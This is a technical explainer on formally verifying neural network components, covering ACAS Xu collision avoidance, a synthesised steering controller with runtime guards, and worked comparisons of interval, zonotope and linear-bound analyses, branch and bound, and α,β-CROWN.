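# Abstract interpretation and program synthesis for safeguarding neural network components

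## What it means to safeguard a neural component

Abstract interpretation and program synthesis are methods for reasoning about computer programs, and researchers now apply both to neural networks. Abstract interpretation computes bounds on what a program can do over a whole set of inputs. Program synthesis automatically searches for a program that meets a stated requirement. The network is usually a neural component, meaning a trained network that is one part of a larger system such as an aircraft's avionics, a car or a data centre's cooling plant. Other parts of the system act on the network's outputs, so a wrong output can cause a collision or an overheated server.

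### Two components and the limits of testing

The oldest standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about memory on certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the prototype. Each network takes five measurements: the distance to an intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network then scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score marks the best action.

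A controller that steers a vehicle is a different kind of component, because each of its outputs changes its next input. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Zhu, Magill and colleagues trained a network to keep a simulated car out of the canals on either side of a road. The system has four state variables, and the network chooses an action every hundredth of a second. In 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each, the network violated the safety condition 61 times.

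Those 61 failures show that the steering network is unsafe, but a run of tests without failures would not have proved it safe. Seven of the fifteen networks in the same experiments never failed in 1,000 runs, but an untested starting state might still lead to a failure. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance simulated 1.5 million encounters, which Katz and colleagues judge insufficient for the networks. Distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so any finite sample leaves infinitely many inputs untested. An engineer also cannot assume that a network behaves similarly at neighbouring points, since even very accurate image classifiers can change their answer when someone alters the pixels by an amount too small to see.

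### Networks as programs, and specifications

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b, which together make an affine map. A hidden layer then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero:

y = max(0, Wx + b)

Once training has fixed the values of W and b, the network is an ordinary program with no loops, so methods for analysing software can be applied to it. *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning* (Urban, 2025) writes out a small network line by line as additions, multiplications and tests of the form "if negative, set to zero".

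ReLU networks are hard to analyze because each ReLU tests whether its input is negative. If an analyst knows which ReLUs receive negative inputs, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, which standard solvers handle well. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and each collision-avoidance network has 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input violates a linear property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

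Before anyone can prove that a network behaves, someone has to state what behaving means. A specification is a precise statement of allowed behaviour, usually a precondition P on the inputs and a postcondition Q on the outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, express the verification problem for a network f as deciding whether

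for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

One safety rule for ACAS Xu covers an intruder that is straight ahead and closing. The precondition puts the intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, and flying almost exactly towards the aircraft, with a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians. It also puts the aircraft's speed at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder's at 960 or more. The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved that the rule holds for all of the infinitely many encounters in this region, on all 42 networks to which it applies, in a little under eight hours of total computation.

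Engineers could write this rule because distance and heading mean something to a pilot. Specifications are much harder to write for images, because a single pixel has no such meaning. Researchers therefore often fall back on local robustness, which requires a network's answer to stay the same near a given input x. The precondition admits every x′ in which no coordinate differs from that of x by more than a stated distance δ, and the postcondition requires the same answer for x′ as for x. Katz and colleagues tested five points on a collision-avoidance network. At one of them, they proved robustness for δ = 0.025 and found an input that changed the advisory for δ = 0.05. Local robustness does not imply that the answer at x is right, and it places no constraint on inputs further away.

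A method that checks specifications is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every property. The procedure of Katz and colleagues is mathematically both sound and complete, but when the program checked another of their properties, it ran out of time on 4 of the 45 networks. Much of the later work gives up completeness in exchange for speed.

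### Abstract interpretation

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 as a general theory of program analysis, long before anyone used it on neural networks. Cousot (2024), in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, reproduces Radhia Cousot's early notes on analyzing programs with intervals. The theory responds to the fact that no tool, even in principle, can always finish, never err and settle every question about arbitrary programs. Cousot's overview *Abstract Interpretation* explains that a tool can be sound and certain to finish, but it will then sometimes raise false alarms.

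The method replaces a set of values that is too large to list with a simple shape that contains it. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, give a small example with two units of a network. Suppose that the pair of units can take the values (0, 1) or (3, −9). These two points form the concrete set C. Abstraction, written α, maps C to an enclosure, and with intervals the enclosure records only that the first unit lies between 0 and 3 and the second between −9 and 1. Concretisation, written γ, goes the other way and returns all the points that the enclosure describes. Among them is (1, 0), which was never in C. Such extra points do no harm to soundness, which requires only that no real point goes missing:

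C ⊆ γ(α(C))

The analysis then carries the enclosure through the network one operation at a time. For each operation it uses an abstract transformer, a rule that takes an enclosure of the operation's inputs to an enclosure of its outputs. If the second unit above passes through a ReLU, its interval [−9, 1] becomes [0, 1]. Let F be the exact effect of an operation on a set of points and T the transformer. T is sound if, for every enclosure D,

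F(γ(D)) ⊆ γ(T(D)).

Sound transformers remain sound when composed. An analysis that starts from an enclosure of the precondition therefore ends with an enclosure of every output the network can produce from inputs satisfying that precondition. If this final enclosure lies inside the postcondition, the analysis has proved the specification without running the network on any input.

If part of the enclosure lies outside the safe region, the result is inconclusive, because that part may consist entirely of extra points introduced by the approximation. Urban compares this to a shopper who rounds each price up. The four items cost €75.60 in total and the rounded prices add up to €80, so a shopper with €80 can be sure of paying. A shopper with €78 could also pay, but can't tell that from the rounded total.

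Her slides show the same thing in a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two output scores, the larger of which decides the answer. Interval analysis places the scores in [0, 10] and [−4, 4]. These ranges overlap, so the analysis cannot rule out that the second score overtakes the first, and it raises an alarm. The true ranges are [2, 8] and [−1, 1], so the answer never changes. The proof fails because intervals do not record which quantities rise and fall together. Other abstract domains, the families of shapes from which an analyst picks the enclosures, keep some of that information but require more computation.

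Failing to prove that a network meets its specification does not show that the network violates it. To show a violation, a verifier has to produce an actual input on which the network breaks the specification. When it finds neither a proof nor such an input, it should return "unknown", which Singh and colleagues list as one of the three answers a verifier may return.

### Program synthesis, invariants and guards

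Bounding tries to prove properties of the network without changing it. Program synthesis can instead supply a second, much simpler program that is easier to verify and can replace the network when needed. The synthesiser searches a space of candidate programs, and a checker tests candidates against a specification. The space is often defined by a sketch, which is a partial program with unknowns for the search to fill in. *TerpreT* (2016) gives an example with one unknown integer and one assertion, where the synthesiser finds the value 3 for the integer. For the steering problem, Zhu and colleagues used a sketch in which the action is a weighted sum of the four state variables plus a constant, so the search has to find only five numbers, compared with the network's tens of thousands of weights.

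Trying every candidate program is infeasible for most search spaces, as *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties* (2026) notes. The usual remedy is counterexample-guided synthesis, which, according to *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), began as a way to complete sketches against a reference program. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes it as a loop with two phases. The synthesiser finds a candidate that meets the specification on a small set of inputs, and the checker then looks for any input on which the candidate fails. If there is none, the candidate is correct and the loop ends. Otherwise, the failing input joins the set and the synthesiser tries again.

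A small example shows why this saves work. The sketch is "return the larger of x and h", where h is an unknown whole number from 0 to 10, and the output must be at least 5 for every x from 0 to 10. The candidate h = 0 fails at x = 0. Any later candidate must succeed at x = 0, which eliminates h = 1, 2, 3 and 4 without checking each one separately. The candidate h = 5 meets the requirement for every x.

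The scheme is harder to apply to controllers for two reasons. First, the unknowns are real numbers, and many standard search techniques cannot produce constants that are not in the problem description. Zhu and colleagues therefore use random search to adjust the numbers so that the program imitates the network on simulated runs, with a heavy penalty for unsafe states. Second, the checker is incomplete in their setting, so it may fail to verify a candidate and still find no counterexample to return.

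A checker for a controller faces a further problem, since the car must stay out of the canal at every future step and no simulation runs for ever. The standard answer is an inductive invariant: a set of states that contains the starting states and that no permitted step leaves. To prove safety, Zhu and colleagues look for a set I that meets three conditions:

- I contains every starting state.
- I contains no unsafe state.
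- From any state in I, one step under the program leads to a state in I.

A system that starts in I therefore stays in I and never reaches an unsafe state. The third condition is the hardest to meet. A car that is still on the road but points sharply at the canal is safe at that moment, but the set I must exclude that state if the program cannot turn the car back in time. As with abstract interpretation, a failed search does not show that the system is unsafe, because Zhu and colleagues search only among sets with a chosen mathematical form.

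The proof covers the synthesised program but not the network that the program imitates. While the system runs, a separate program called a guard (often "shield" in the literature) therefore checks the network's proposed actions and replaces any that could be unsafe. In Zhu and colleagues' version, the guard uses a model of the car's motion to predict the next state. If that state lies in I, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the guard substitutes the synthesised program's action, which keeps the system in I. On the steering task, the guard intervened 236 times in five million decisions and prevented the violations.

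A state outside I has not been proved safe but may still be safe, so a guard can override harmless actions. A guard is permissive if it rarely does this. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) uses the counterexample-guided loop to search for permissive guards. Interventions tend to reduce performance because the simple program is usually worse at the task than the network. In the steering experiment, the program took more than three times as many steps as the network to bring the car to a steady course.

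### Four views of assurance

Researchers draw on these ideas in four ways. Some compute bounds on a finished network and accept that they will fail to prove certain true properties. Others train the network so that the bounds are tight enough for a proof, which tends to reduce accuracy. A third group, which includes Zhu and colleagues, leaves the network unproved and guards it. Zhu and colleagues found the network verifiers of the time ineffective for a controller that runs without a time limit. A fourth group relies on statistical evidence, in which an evaluator samples the network's behaviour and bounds the probability of failure without needing access to its weights. These groups disagree about where the specifications come from, whether a proof about a component extends to the whole system, how far the methods apply to large models such as those inside software agents, and whether the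 verifiers themselves can be trusted.

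## Bounding a network's outputs with abstract domains

In the first view of assurance, the trained network is a program. An analyzer leaves it unchanged and computes a set containing every output the network can produce on a given set of inputs. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) extended this method to networks of realistic size. One experiment started with an image of a handwritten 8 and allowed each of its 84 brightest pixels to become brighter independently. With 64-bit numbers, this allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different images. A single run of the analyzer proved that a network classifies all of them as an 8.

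That network was convolutional, which means it slides small filters across the picture. Earlier sound analyzers could not handle such networks. But a convolution is an affine map that repeats the same few weights at each position, so the rules for ordinary layers also cover it. The largest networks in the AI2 experiments had 53,000 neurons. On fully connected networks with at least 1,200 neurons, AI2 took a few minutes to prove properties that took hours with the solver of Katz and colleagues.

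How much such a run can prove depends on the abstract domain. Gehr and colleagues illustrate this with the points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them contains nine points with whole-number coordinates. A zonotope, which in two dimensions is a polygon symmetric about its centre, can enclose them while containing only seven such points, and a general polygon only five. Suppose a network computes 2x₁ − x₂ and must never output less than −2. Its outputs for the four original points are −1, 1, −1 and 2, so the property holds. But the box also contains (0, 3), where the output would be −3, so an analysis with boxes cannot prove the property. The zonotope and the polygon are both tight enough to prove it.

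General polyhedra, which extend such polygons to many dimensions, are the most precise of these shapes, but computing the best enclosure of a ReLU layer takes exponential time. Singh and colleagues explain in their 2025 monograph that other shapes from conventional program analysis also work badly. Octagons, for example, take more computation than boxes and are no more precise on a network's affine steps. Researchers therefore designed new domains and abstract transformers for neural networks.

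### A small network with a true property

A network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output is enough to compare the main domains. Both inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes

a = x₁ + x₂

b = x₁ − x₂

y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b).

The specification is that y never exceeds 2.5. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) explains its analyzer, DeepPoly, with a running example whose first half is this same network.

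A short argument by cases proves the property. If a and b are both positive, then y = a + b = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, y equals that one, and neither can exceed 2. If neither is positive, y is 0. The true range of y is therefore [0, 2]. A network with thousands of ReLUs has far too many cases for such an argument, so each of the three analyses below covers all the cases with a single enclosure.

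### Intervals

An interval analysis stores a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each unit. For an affine layer it is convenient to store the same information as a centre c = (l + u)/2 and a radius r = (u − l)/2. If the layer computes Wx + k, where k is its list of constants, the new centres and radii are

c′ = Wc + k

r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. The signs disappear because each input can move in either direction, and the widest output occurs when all the movements add up. A ReLU then turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

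In the example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. The weights for a are 1 and 1, and those for b are 1 and −1, so all four entries of |W| are 1. Both a and b therefore have centre 0 and radius 2, which gives each the range [−2, 2]. The ReLUs turn each range into [0, 2], so the sum of their outputs lies in [0, 4]. Since 4 exceeds 2.5, the analysis does not prove the bound of 2.5.

Every individual range is exact up to the last step, so a can reach 2, and so can b. They cannot both reach 2 on the same input, because a + b = 2x₁, and x₁ would have to be 2. The possible pairs (a, b) fill a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The intervals describe the surrounding square, which has twice the area, and the false maximum of 4 comes from the square's corner at (2, 2).

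### Zonotopes

A zonotope analysis keeps track of which quantities move together. It writes every unit as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1:

z = α₀ + α₁ε₁ + α₂ε₂ + … + αₚεₚ

If the same symbol appears in two units, the two units vary together. For a whole layer, the centres form a list c and the coefficients a matrix G, which Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, call the generator matrix. An affine layer changes them to

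c′ = Wc + k

G′ = WG.

This step is exact, unlike the interval rule, because the coefficients keep their signs and can cancel. The range of a single unit is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

In the example x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so

a = ε₁ + ε₂

b = ε₁ − ε₂.

Each still has the range [−2, 2], but together the two expressions describe exactly the diamond. The zonotope has lost nothing so far.

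If a ReLU's input is never negative in the region, the output equals the input and the expression stays as it is; if the input is never positive, the output is 0. A ReLU is unstable if its input can be negative or positive within the region, and its output then follows a bent line that no zonotope can match. AI2 handled these ReLUs one at a time by cutting the zonotope in two at zero, treating the halves separately and enclosing both results in a new zonotope. The halves are generally not zonotopes, so the cut also needs an approximation.

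Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, replaced the cutting and rejoining with a single formula in an analyzer called DeepZ. For an unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u], the formula encloses the output in a band between two parallel lines of slope λ:

ReLU(z) → λz + μ + με_new

λ = u/(u − l)

μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

The new noise symbol ε_new moves the value between the lower line, λz, and the upper line, λz + 2μ. Other slopes between 0 and 1 also give sound bands, but λ = u/(u − l) minimizes the band's area. Up to this slope, the area is (1 − λ)u(u − l), which shrinks as λ increases. From this slope upward, the area is λ(−l)(u − l), which grows as λ increases.

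With l = −2 and u = 2, the formula gives λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/2. Each of the two ReLUs gets its own new symbol:

ReLU(a) → ½(ε₁ + ε₂) + ½ + ½ε₃

ReLU(b) → ½(ε₁ − ε₂) + ½ + ½ε₄

In the sum, the two ε₂ terms cancel:

y = ε₁ + 1 + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄

The centre is 1 and the coefficients add up to 2, so y lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound is better than the 4 from intervals but still above 2.5. The lower bound is worse because it allows negative values, which a sum of two ReLU outputs never takes. At z = −2 the band runs from −1 to 0, while the true output is 0. Singh and colleagues point out in their monograph that the zonotope rule for a ReLU is not more precise than the interval rule in theory, but it usually gives better results because it preserves the connection between a ReLU's input and its output. An analyst can also compute both ranges and intersect them, which here gives [0, 3].

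The DeepZ experiments tested local robustness on images. On a fully connected network of 610 hidden units, DeepZ matched the precision of Fast-Lin, a rival method based on linear approximations, and was up to 2.5 times as fast. AI2 was slower and much less precise than either. On a convolutional network with 88,500 hidden units, Singh and colleagues proved 97% of the robustness properties for handwritten digits when every pixel could change by up to 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average.

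These figures depend heavily on the network and the size of the region. The 88,500-unit network had been trained with DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to bound. On a smaller network trained the same way, the analysis proved 97% of properties for a pixel change of 0.1, 79% for 0.2 and 37% for 0.3. Some of the unproved properties may be true, like the one in the example. The average time also rose from 5 to 17 seconds, because larger regions make more ReLUs unstable and each adds a noise symbol.

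### Linear bounds

The band for an unstable ReLU must have parallel sides, because a zonotope is symmetric about its centre. The next family of methods drops this requirement and gives each unit a separate lower and upper bound, each a linear expression in earlier units. Zhang and colleagues' CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) both work this way, and the monograph by Singh and colleagues treats them as one abstract domain. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes DeepPoly as one of the most widely used certifiers of its kind. For every unit z, the analysis stores two numbers and two linear expressions:

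l ≤ z ≤ u

L ≤ z ≤ U

An affine unit needs no approximation, since L and U are both the weighted sum that defines it. For an unstable ReLU, three straight lines enclose the output as tightly as possible when the analysis considers that ReLU alone:

ReLU(z) ≥ 0

ReLU(z) ≥ z

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upwards between them, so it never rises above the line. The three lines form a triangle with half the area of DeepZ's band.

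DeepPoly keeps the upper line but only one of the two lower ones, because the number of bounds would otherwise multiply. If ReLU(a) had the lower bounds 0 and a, and ReLU(b) had 0 and b, their sum would have the four lower bounds 0, a, b and a + b. A sum of p such units would have 2ᵖ. Any line λz with a slope λ between 0 and 1 is also a sound lower bound, but DeepPoly uses only slopes 0 and 1 and picks the one that leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines. The area is ½u(u − l) for slope 0 and ½(−l)(u − l) for slope 1, so it picks 0 when u ≤ −l and 1 otherwise.

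In the example, u = 2 and l = −2, so the areas are equal, and Singh and colleagues take slope 0. This gives

0 ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ ½a + 1

0 ≤ ReLU(b) ≤ ½b + 1.

Turning these expressions into a numerical bound on y takes a procedure called back-substitution. It replaces each unit in the expression for y with that unit's own linear bound, then does the same for the units that appear, and continues back to the inputs:

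y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

y ≤ (½a + 1) + (½b + 1) = ½a + ½b + 2

y ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2

y ≤ 3

The lower bounds add up to 0, so the result is [0, 3]. The last substitution tightens the upper bound from 4 to 3 because x₂ cancels once a and b are both written in terms of the inputs. If the analysis stopped at ½a + ½b + 2 and inserted the largest values of a and b, it would get 4 again.

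To find an upper bound, back-substitution replaces each unit that has a positive coefficient with the unit's upper bound, and each unit that has a negative coefficient with its lower bound. In networks with negative weights, the lower slope can therefore affect an upper bound. For example, the difference ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) in the same network has a true maximum of 2. With slope 0 for ReLU(b), the upper bound is ½a + 1, which is at most 2. With slope 1, it is ½a + 1 − b, or −½x₁ + 1½x₂ + 1, which can reach 3. Choosing the slope that gives the smallest area is only a rule of thumb, because the best slope depends on how later layers use the unit, and DeepPoly chooses the slope before it analyses those layers.

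Once the bound is a linear expression in the inputs, finding its largest value is easy. For an expression Ax + k and a region of radius ε around a point x₀, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the maximum in closed form as

Ax₀ + ε‖A‖_q + k.

If the region limits the change to x in the ℓₚ norm, q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. For a region that limits each input separately, p is infinite and q is 1, so ‖A‖_q is the sum of the absolute values of A's coefficients. In the example, A = (1, 0), x₀ = (0, 0), ε = 1 and k = 2, so the result is again 3.

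The final check should also use the linear expressions. The full example in the DeepPoly paper has a second hidden layer and two outputs, and the specification requires the first output to exceed the second. Their ranges, [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], overlap, so comparing them cannot prove the property. Singh and colleagues add one more unit that computes the first output minus the second, and apply back-substitution to it. This bounds the difference within [1, 4], so it is always positive and the property holds.

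### Why all three analyses fail

The three analyses bound the output of the small network by [0, 4], [−1, 3] and [0, 3], while the true range is [0, 2]. If the specification had allowed y to reach 3, only zonotopes and linear bounds would have proved it. With the limit at 2.5, all three fail to prove the property, even though it holds. Intervals fail partly because they discard the relation between a and b. The other two methods keep this relation, and their remaining error comes from the unstable ReLUs.

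Even without any ReLU, interval bounds can become much too wide because they discard the relations between variables. Suppose a and b go through the same weights a second time. The results are a + b = 2x₁ and a − b = 2x₂, each with the exact range [−2, 2], but the interval rule doubles the radius again and gives [−4, 4]. After ten such layers, the true range is [−32, 32] and the intervals give [−1,024, 1,024]. Zonotopes and back-substituted linear bounds are exact on this chain, however long it is.

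The unstable ReLUs introduce error at the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where a = b = 1, so each ReLU outputs 1 and y = 2. The upper line ½z + 1 allows each output to be 1.5, which gives y an upper bound of 3. Changing the lower slope cannot reduce this bound, because both ReLUs have positive weights in y and the upper bound uses only their upper lines. A slope of ½ for both lower lines gives the same interval as the zonotope, [−1, 3], and a slope of 1 gives [−2, 3].

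Star sets, another domain the monograph describes, keep all three lines of the triangle for every ReLU and find the bounds by linear programming, which takes more computation than back-substitution. They would also give 3 on this network, since the point where both ReLUs output 1.5 satisfies every constraint. Each triangle is the tightest convex enclosure of one ReLU, but it contains no information about the other ReLU's output on the same input. An analysis can exclude the false maximum by enclosing several ReLUs jointly or by splitting the region into parts.

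The effect of instability becomes clear on a smaller region. Athavale and colleagues analyse the same network with both inputs between 0 and 1. In that region a lies in [0, 2], so its ReLU is stable and adds no error, while b lies in [−1, 1] and is still unstable. They enclose ReLU(b) in a wider band than necessary and report [0, 3] for y. With DeepZ's formula, λ is ½ and μ is ¼, and the result is

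y = ¾ε₁ + ¼ε₂ + ¼ε₃ + 1¼

which lies in [0, 2.5]. Linear bounds give the same range, so on this smaller region both methods prove the property. Intervals give [0, 3] and still fail. The true maximum is 2 here too, so the excess has fallen from 1 to ½ now that one of the two ReLUs is stable.

In deeper networks, errors from one layer create further errors in the next. The largest vertical gap between an unstable ReLU and its upper line occurs at z = 0, where it is

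−ul/(u − l).

For a range [−u, u] this error is u/2, so an input range twice as wide allows twice the error. A range that is too wide can also make a stable ReLU look unstable. Suppose the example network has one more unit, which computes ReLU(y − 2.5). Its input never exceeds −0.5, so its true output is always 0. But linear bounds put the input in [−2.5, 0.5], so the analysis has to treat the ReLU as unstable. It then allows outputs up to 0.5, and the bounds on any later layer have to include this spurious variation.

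Back-substitution reduces the accumulated imprecision but does not eliminate it. It avoids replacing a unit with a plain interval halfway through the network, but the upper line of each ReLU still depends on the bounds l and u computed for that ReLU's input. If those bounds are loose, the line is also loose, and later substitutions do not correct it. DeepPoly therefore applies back-substitution to every hidden unit in turn, not only to the output.

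### Cost and memory

The more an analysis records about relations between units, the more it has to compute and store.

| Domain | Stored for each unit | Work for one affine layer | Range of y in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Two numbers | About two ordinary passes through the layer | [0, 4] |
| Zonotopes | A centre and one coefficient per noise symbol | About one ordinary pass per noise symbol | [−1, 3] |
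| Linear bounds | Two numbers and two linear expressions | Back-substitution through all earlier layers | [0, 3] |

Intervals need so little computation that many verifiers try them first and move on to a more demanding domain only if intervals fail. The computation and memory that a zonotope needs depend on the number of inputs that can vary and the number of unstable ReLUs so far. For example, a network that reads images of 784 pixels might have 500 unstable ReLUs before a layer of 1,000 units. The intervals for this layer take 2,000 numbers. The zonotope has up to 1,284 noise symbols, so with the centres it takes up to 1,285,000 numbers. The same network can therefore need little computation on a small input region and much more on a large one, where more ReLUs can be unstable.

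Back-substitution is the most computationally intensive step in computing linear bounds. Singh and colleagues estimate that bounding one unit takes on the order of n²L operations, where n is the width of the widest layer and L is the number of layers. Since there are up to nL units, the whole analysis takes on the order of n³L² operations. Doubling the width of a fully connected network can therefore multiply the work by eight, and doubling the depth can multiply it by four. Back-substitution also needs memory for the intermediate expressions. When it bounds a layer of 1,000 units in terms of an earlier layer of 1,000 units, the lower and upper bounds have up to two million coefficients in total.

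Back-substitution takes less computation than solving two linear programs for every unit, which would give the best bounds that the stored constraints permit. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes back-substitution as a greedy way to solve these programs approximately, and identifies it as the main bottleneck of DeepPoly. Since the bounds for different units in a layer do not depend on one another, a graphics processor can compute many of them at once.

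An implementation can also do less back-substitution by stopping after a few layers and inserting the numerical ranges there, or by using the full procedure for only some of the units. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) summarises blocks of layers so that the substitution can jump over a whole block at once. This saves time and memory but loses some precision. In the small example, stopping one layer early raised the bound from 3 to 4, which is no better than the interval bound.

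For several years, memory and running time limited the size of the networks that could be analyzed. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) compared existing implementations of DeepPoly on image classifiers. The largest network for which any of these implementations completed the analysis was ResNet34, with about 968,000 neurons. The paper's own system, Scepter, works out in advance which coefficients the network's architecture forces to be zero or to repeat. It produced sound bounds for every unit of ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and of VGG-16, with 13.6 million. Scepter computes the same bounds as the general procedure, so it cannot prove a property if DeepPoly's bounds are too loose to prove it.

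## Tightening the bounds and running them on larger networks

In the two-input example, linear bounds give an upper bound of 3, although the true maximum is 2 and the specification allows 2.5. A verifier can remove the excess by splitting the problem into cases where the ReLUs are stable, or by enclosing the two ReLUs together.

### Splitting into cases

The network computes y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b), with a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the verifier first splits on the sign of a. If a ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0, and only the second needs its upper line:

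y ≤ ½b + 1 = ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1 ≤ 2

This settles half of the input square. If a ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs a itself:

y ≤ a + ½b + 1 = 1½x₁ + ½x₂ + 1 ≤ 3

The bound in this half is no better than before, so the verifier splits again, on the sign of b:

if b ≥ 0, then y = a + b = 2x₁ ≤ 2

if b ≤ 0, then y = a = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2

The bound is now 2 in all three cases, which proves the property.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds for a case and splits the case in two if the bounds don't prove the property. It stops when it has proved the property for every case or found an input that violates it. Once the verifier has split on every unstable ReLU, each case contains only linear arithmetic, which a linear-programming solver can decide exactly. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, even though the bounding step alone is incomplete.

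A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs. In the example, linear bounds give an upper bound of 4/3 where x₁ ≤ 0, which is within the limit, and 8/3 where x₁ ≥ 0, which is just above it. Splitting the second half at x₂ = 0 gives two squares with an upper bound of 2.5 each, so three pieces are again enough. Input splitting works well when a network has few inputs. Halving all five input ranges of a collision-avoidance network produces 32 pieces, but doing the same for an image of 784 pixels would produce 2⁷⁸⁴. Verifiers therefore tend to split inputs on small problems and ReLUs on image classifiers.

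The problem is still NP-complete, and branch and bound can need up to 2ᵏ cases for k unstable ReLUs. It often needs far fewer because good bounds settle many cases early and splitting one ReLU can make others stable. The number of cases depends on how tight the bounds are and which ReLU the verifier splits first.

### Optimised slopes and split constraints

The most successful verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which grew out of the CROWN method for linear bounds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues reproduce its developers' description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The Greek letters stand for two sets of numbers that the program adjusts while it runs.

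The α values are the slopes of the lower lines, which DeepPoly fixes in advance. Take the difference ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) in the example, whose true maximum is 2. With slope α for the second ReLU, the upper bound is

½a + 1 − αb = (½ − α)x₁ + (½ + α)x₂ + 1.

Its largest value over the input square is 2 for any α up to ½ and 2α + 1 above that. A program that starts at α = 1 gets a bound of 3. The gradient shows that the bound falls as α falls, so the program lowers α until the bound reaches 2. In a real network, α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of many ReLUs at once, for both the hidden layers and the output. Every intermediate choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so it can stop at any point.

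The β values handle the conditions that splitting introduces. Suppose the example has another unit that computes 2x₁ + x₂. Over the whole input square this unit reaches 3. In the case a ≤ 0, however, x₁ + x₂ cannot be positive, and ordinary back-substitution ignores that condition when it inserts the largest values of x₁ and x₂. The remedy is to subtract the condition, multiplied by some β ≥ 0:

2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂)

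The inequality holds throughout the case because the subtracted term is never positive. The bound is 3 with β = 0 and 2 with β = ½. With β = 1 the right-hand side is x₁, so the bound is 1, the true maximum in this case. The program can search for good values of β the same way it searches for the slopes, without calling a linear-programming solver.

Avoiding the solver lets α,β-CROWN compute bounds with matrix operations, which suit graphics processors, so it can bound many open cases in one batch. For smaller networks, it can instead pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver, which treats whether each ReLU is active as a yes-or-no variable.

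In 2025 the developers added a step called Clip-and-Verify, which discards the parts of a case that the bounds have already shown to be safe and tightens the bounds on hidden layers. It more than halved the problem size and the running time when they verified the stability of neural controllers, according to their entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

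### Enclosing several ReLUs together

Neither better slopes nor an exact linear-programming solver can bring the bound on y below 3 as long as the analysis encloses each ReLU in a separate triangle. In 2019 Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

A multi-neuron relaxation gets past the barrier by using a constraint that involves several ReLUs. The possible pairs (a, b) fill a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). At these corners, ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) equals 2, 2, 0 and 0. The linear expression ½a + ½b + 1 takes exactly the same four values. Because the sum of the two ReLUs is a convex function, a linear expression that matches it at the corners cannot fall below it anywhere inside the diamond. Therefore

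ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) ≤ ½a + ½b + 1 = x₁ + 1 ≤ 2.

Adding the two separate upper lines gave ½a + ½b + 2. The joint constraint removes the excess of 1, which proves the property without splitting. The joint constraint is tighter because it uses the diamond, while the separate lines use only the range [−2, 2] of each input.

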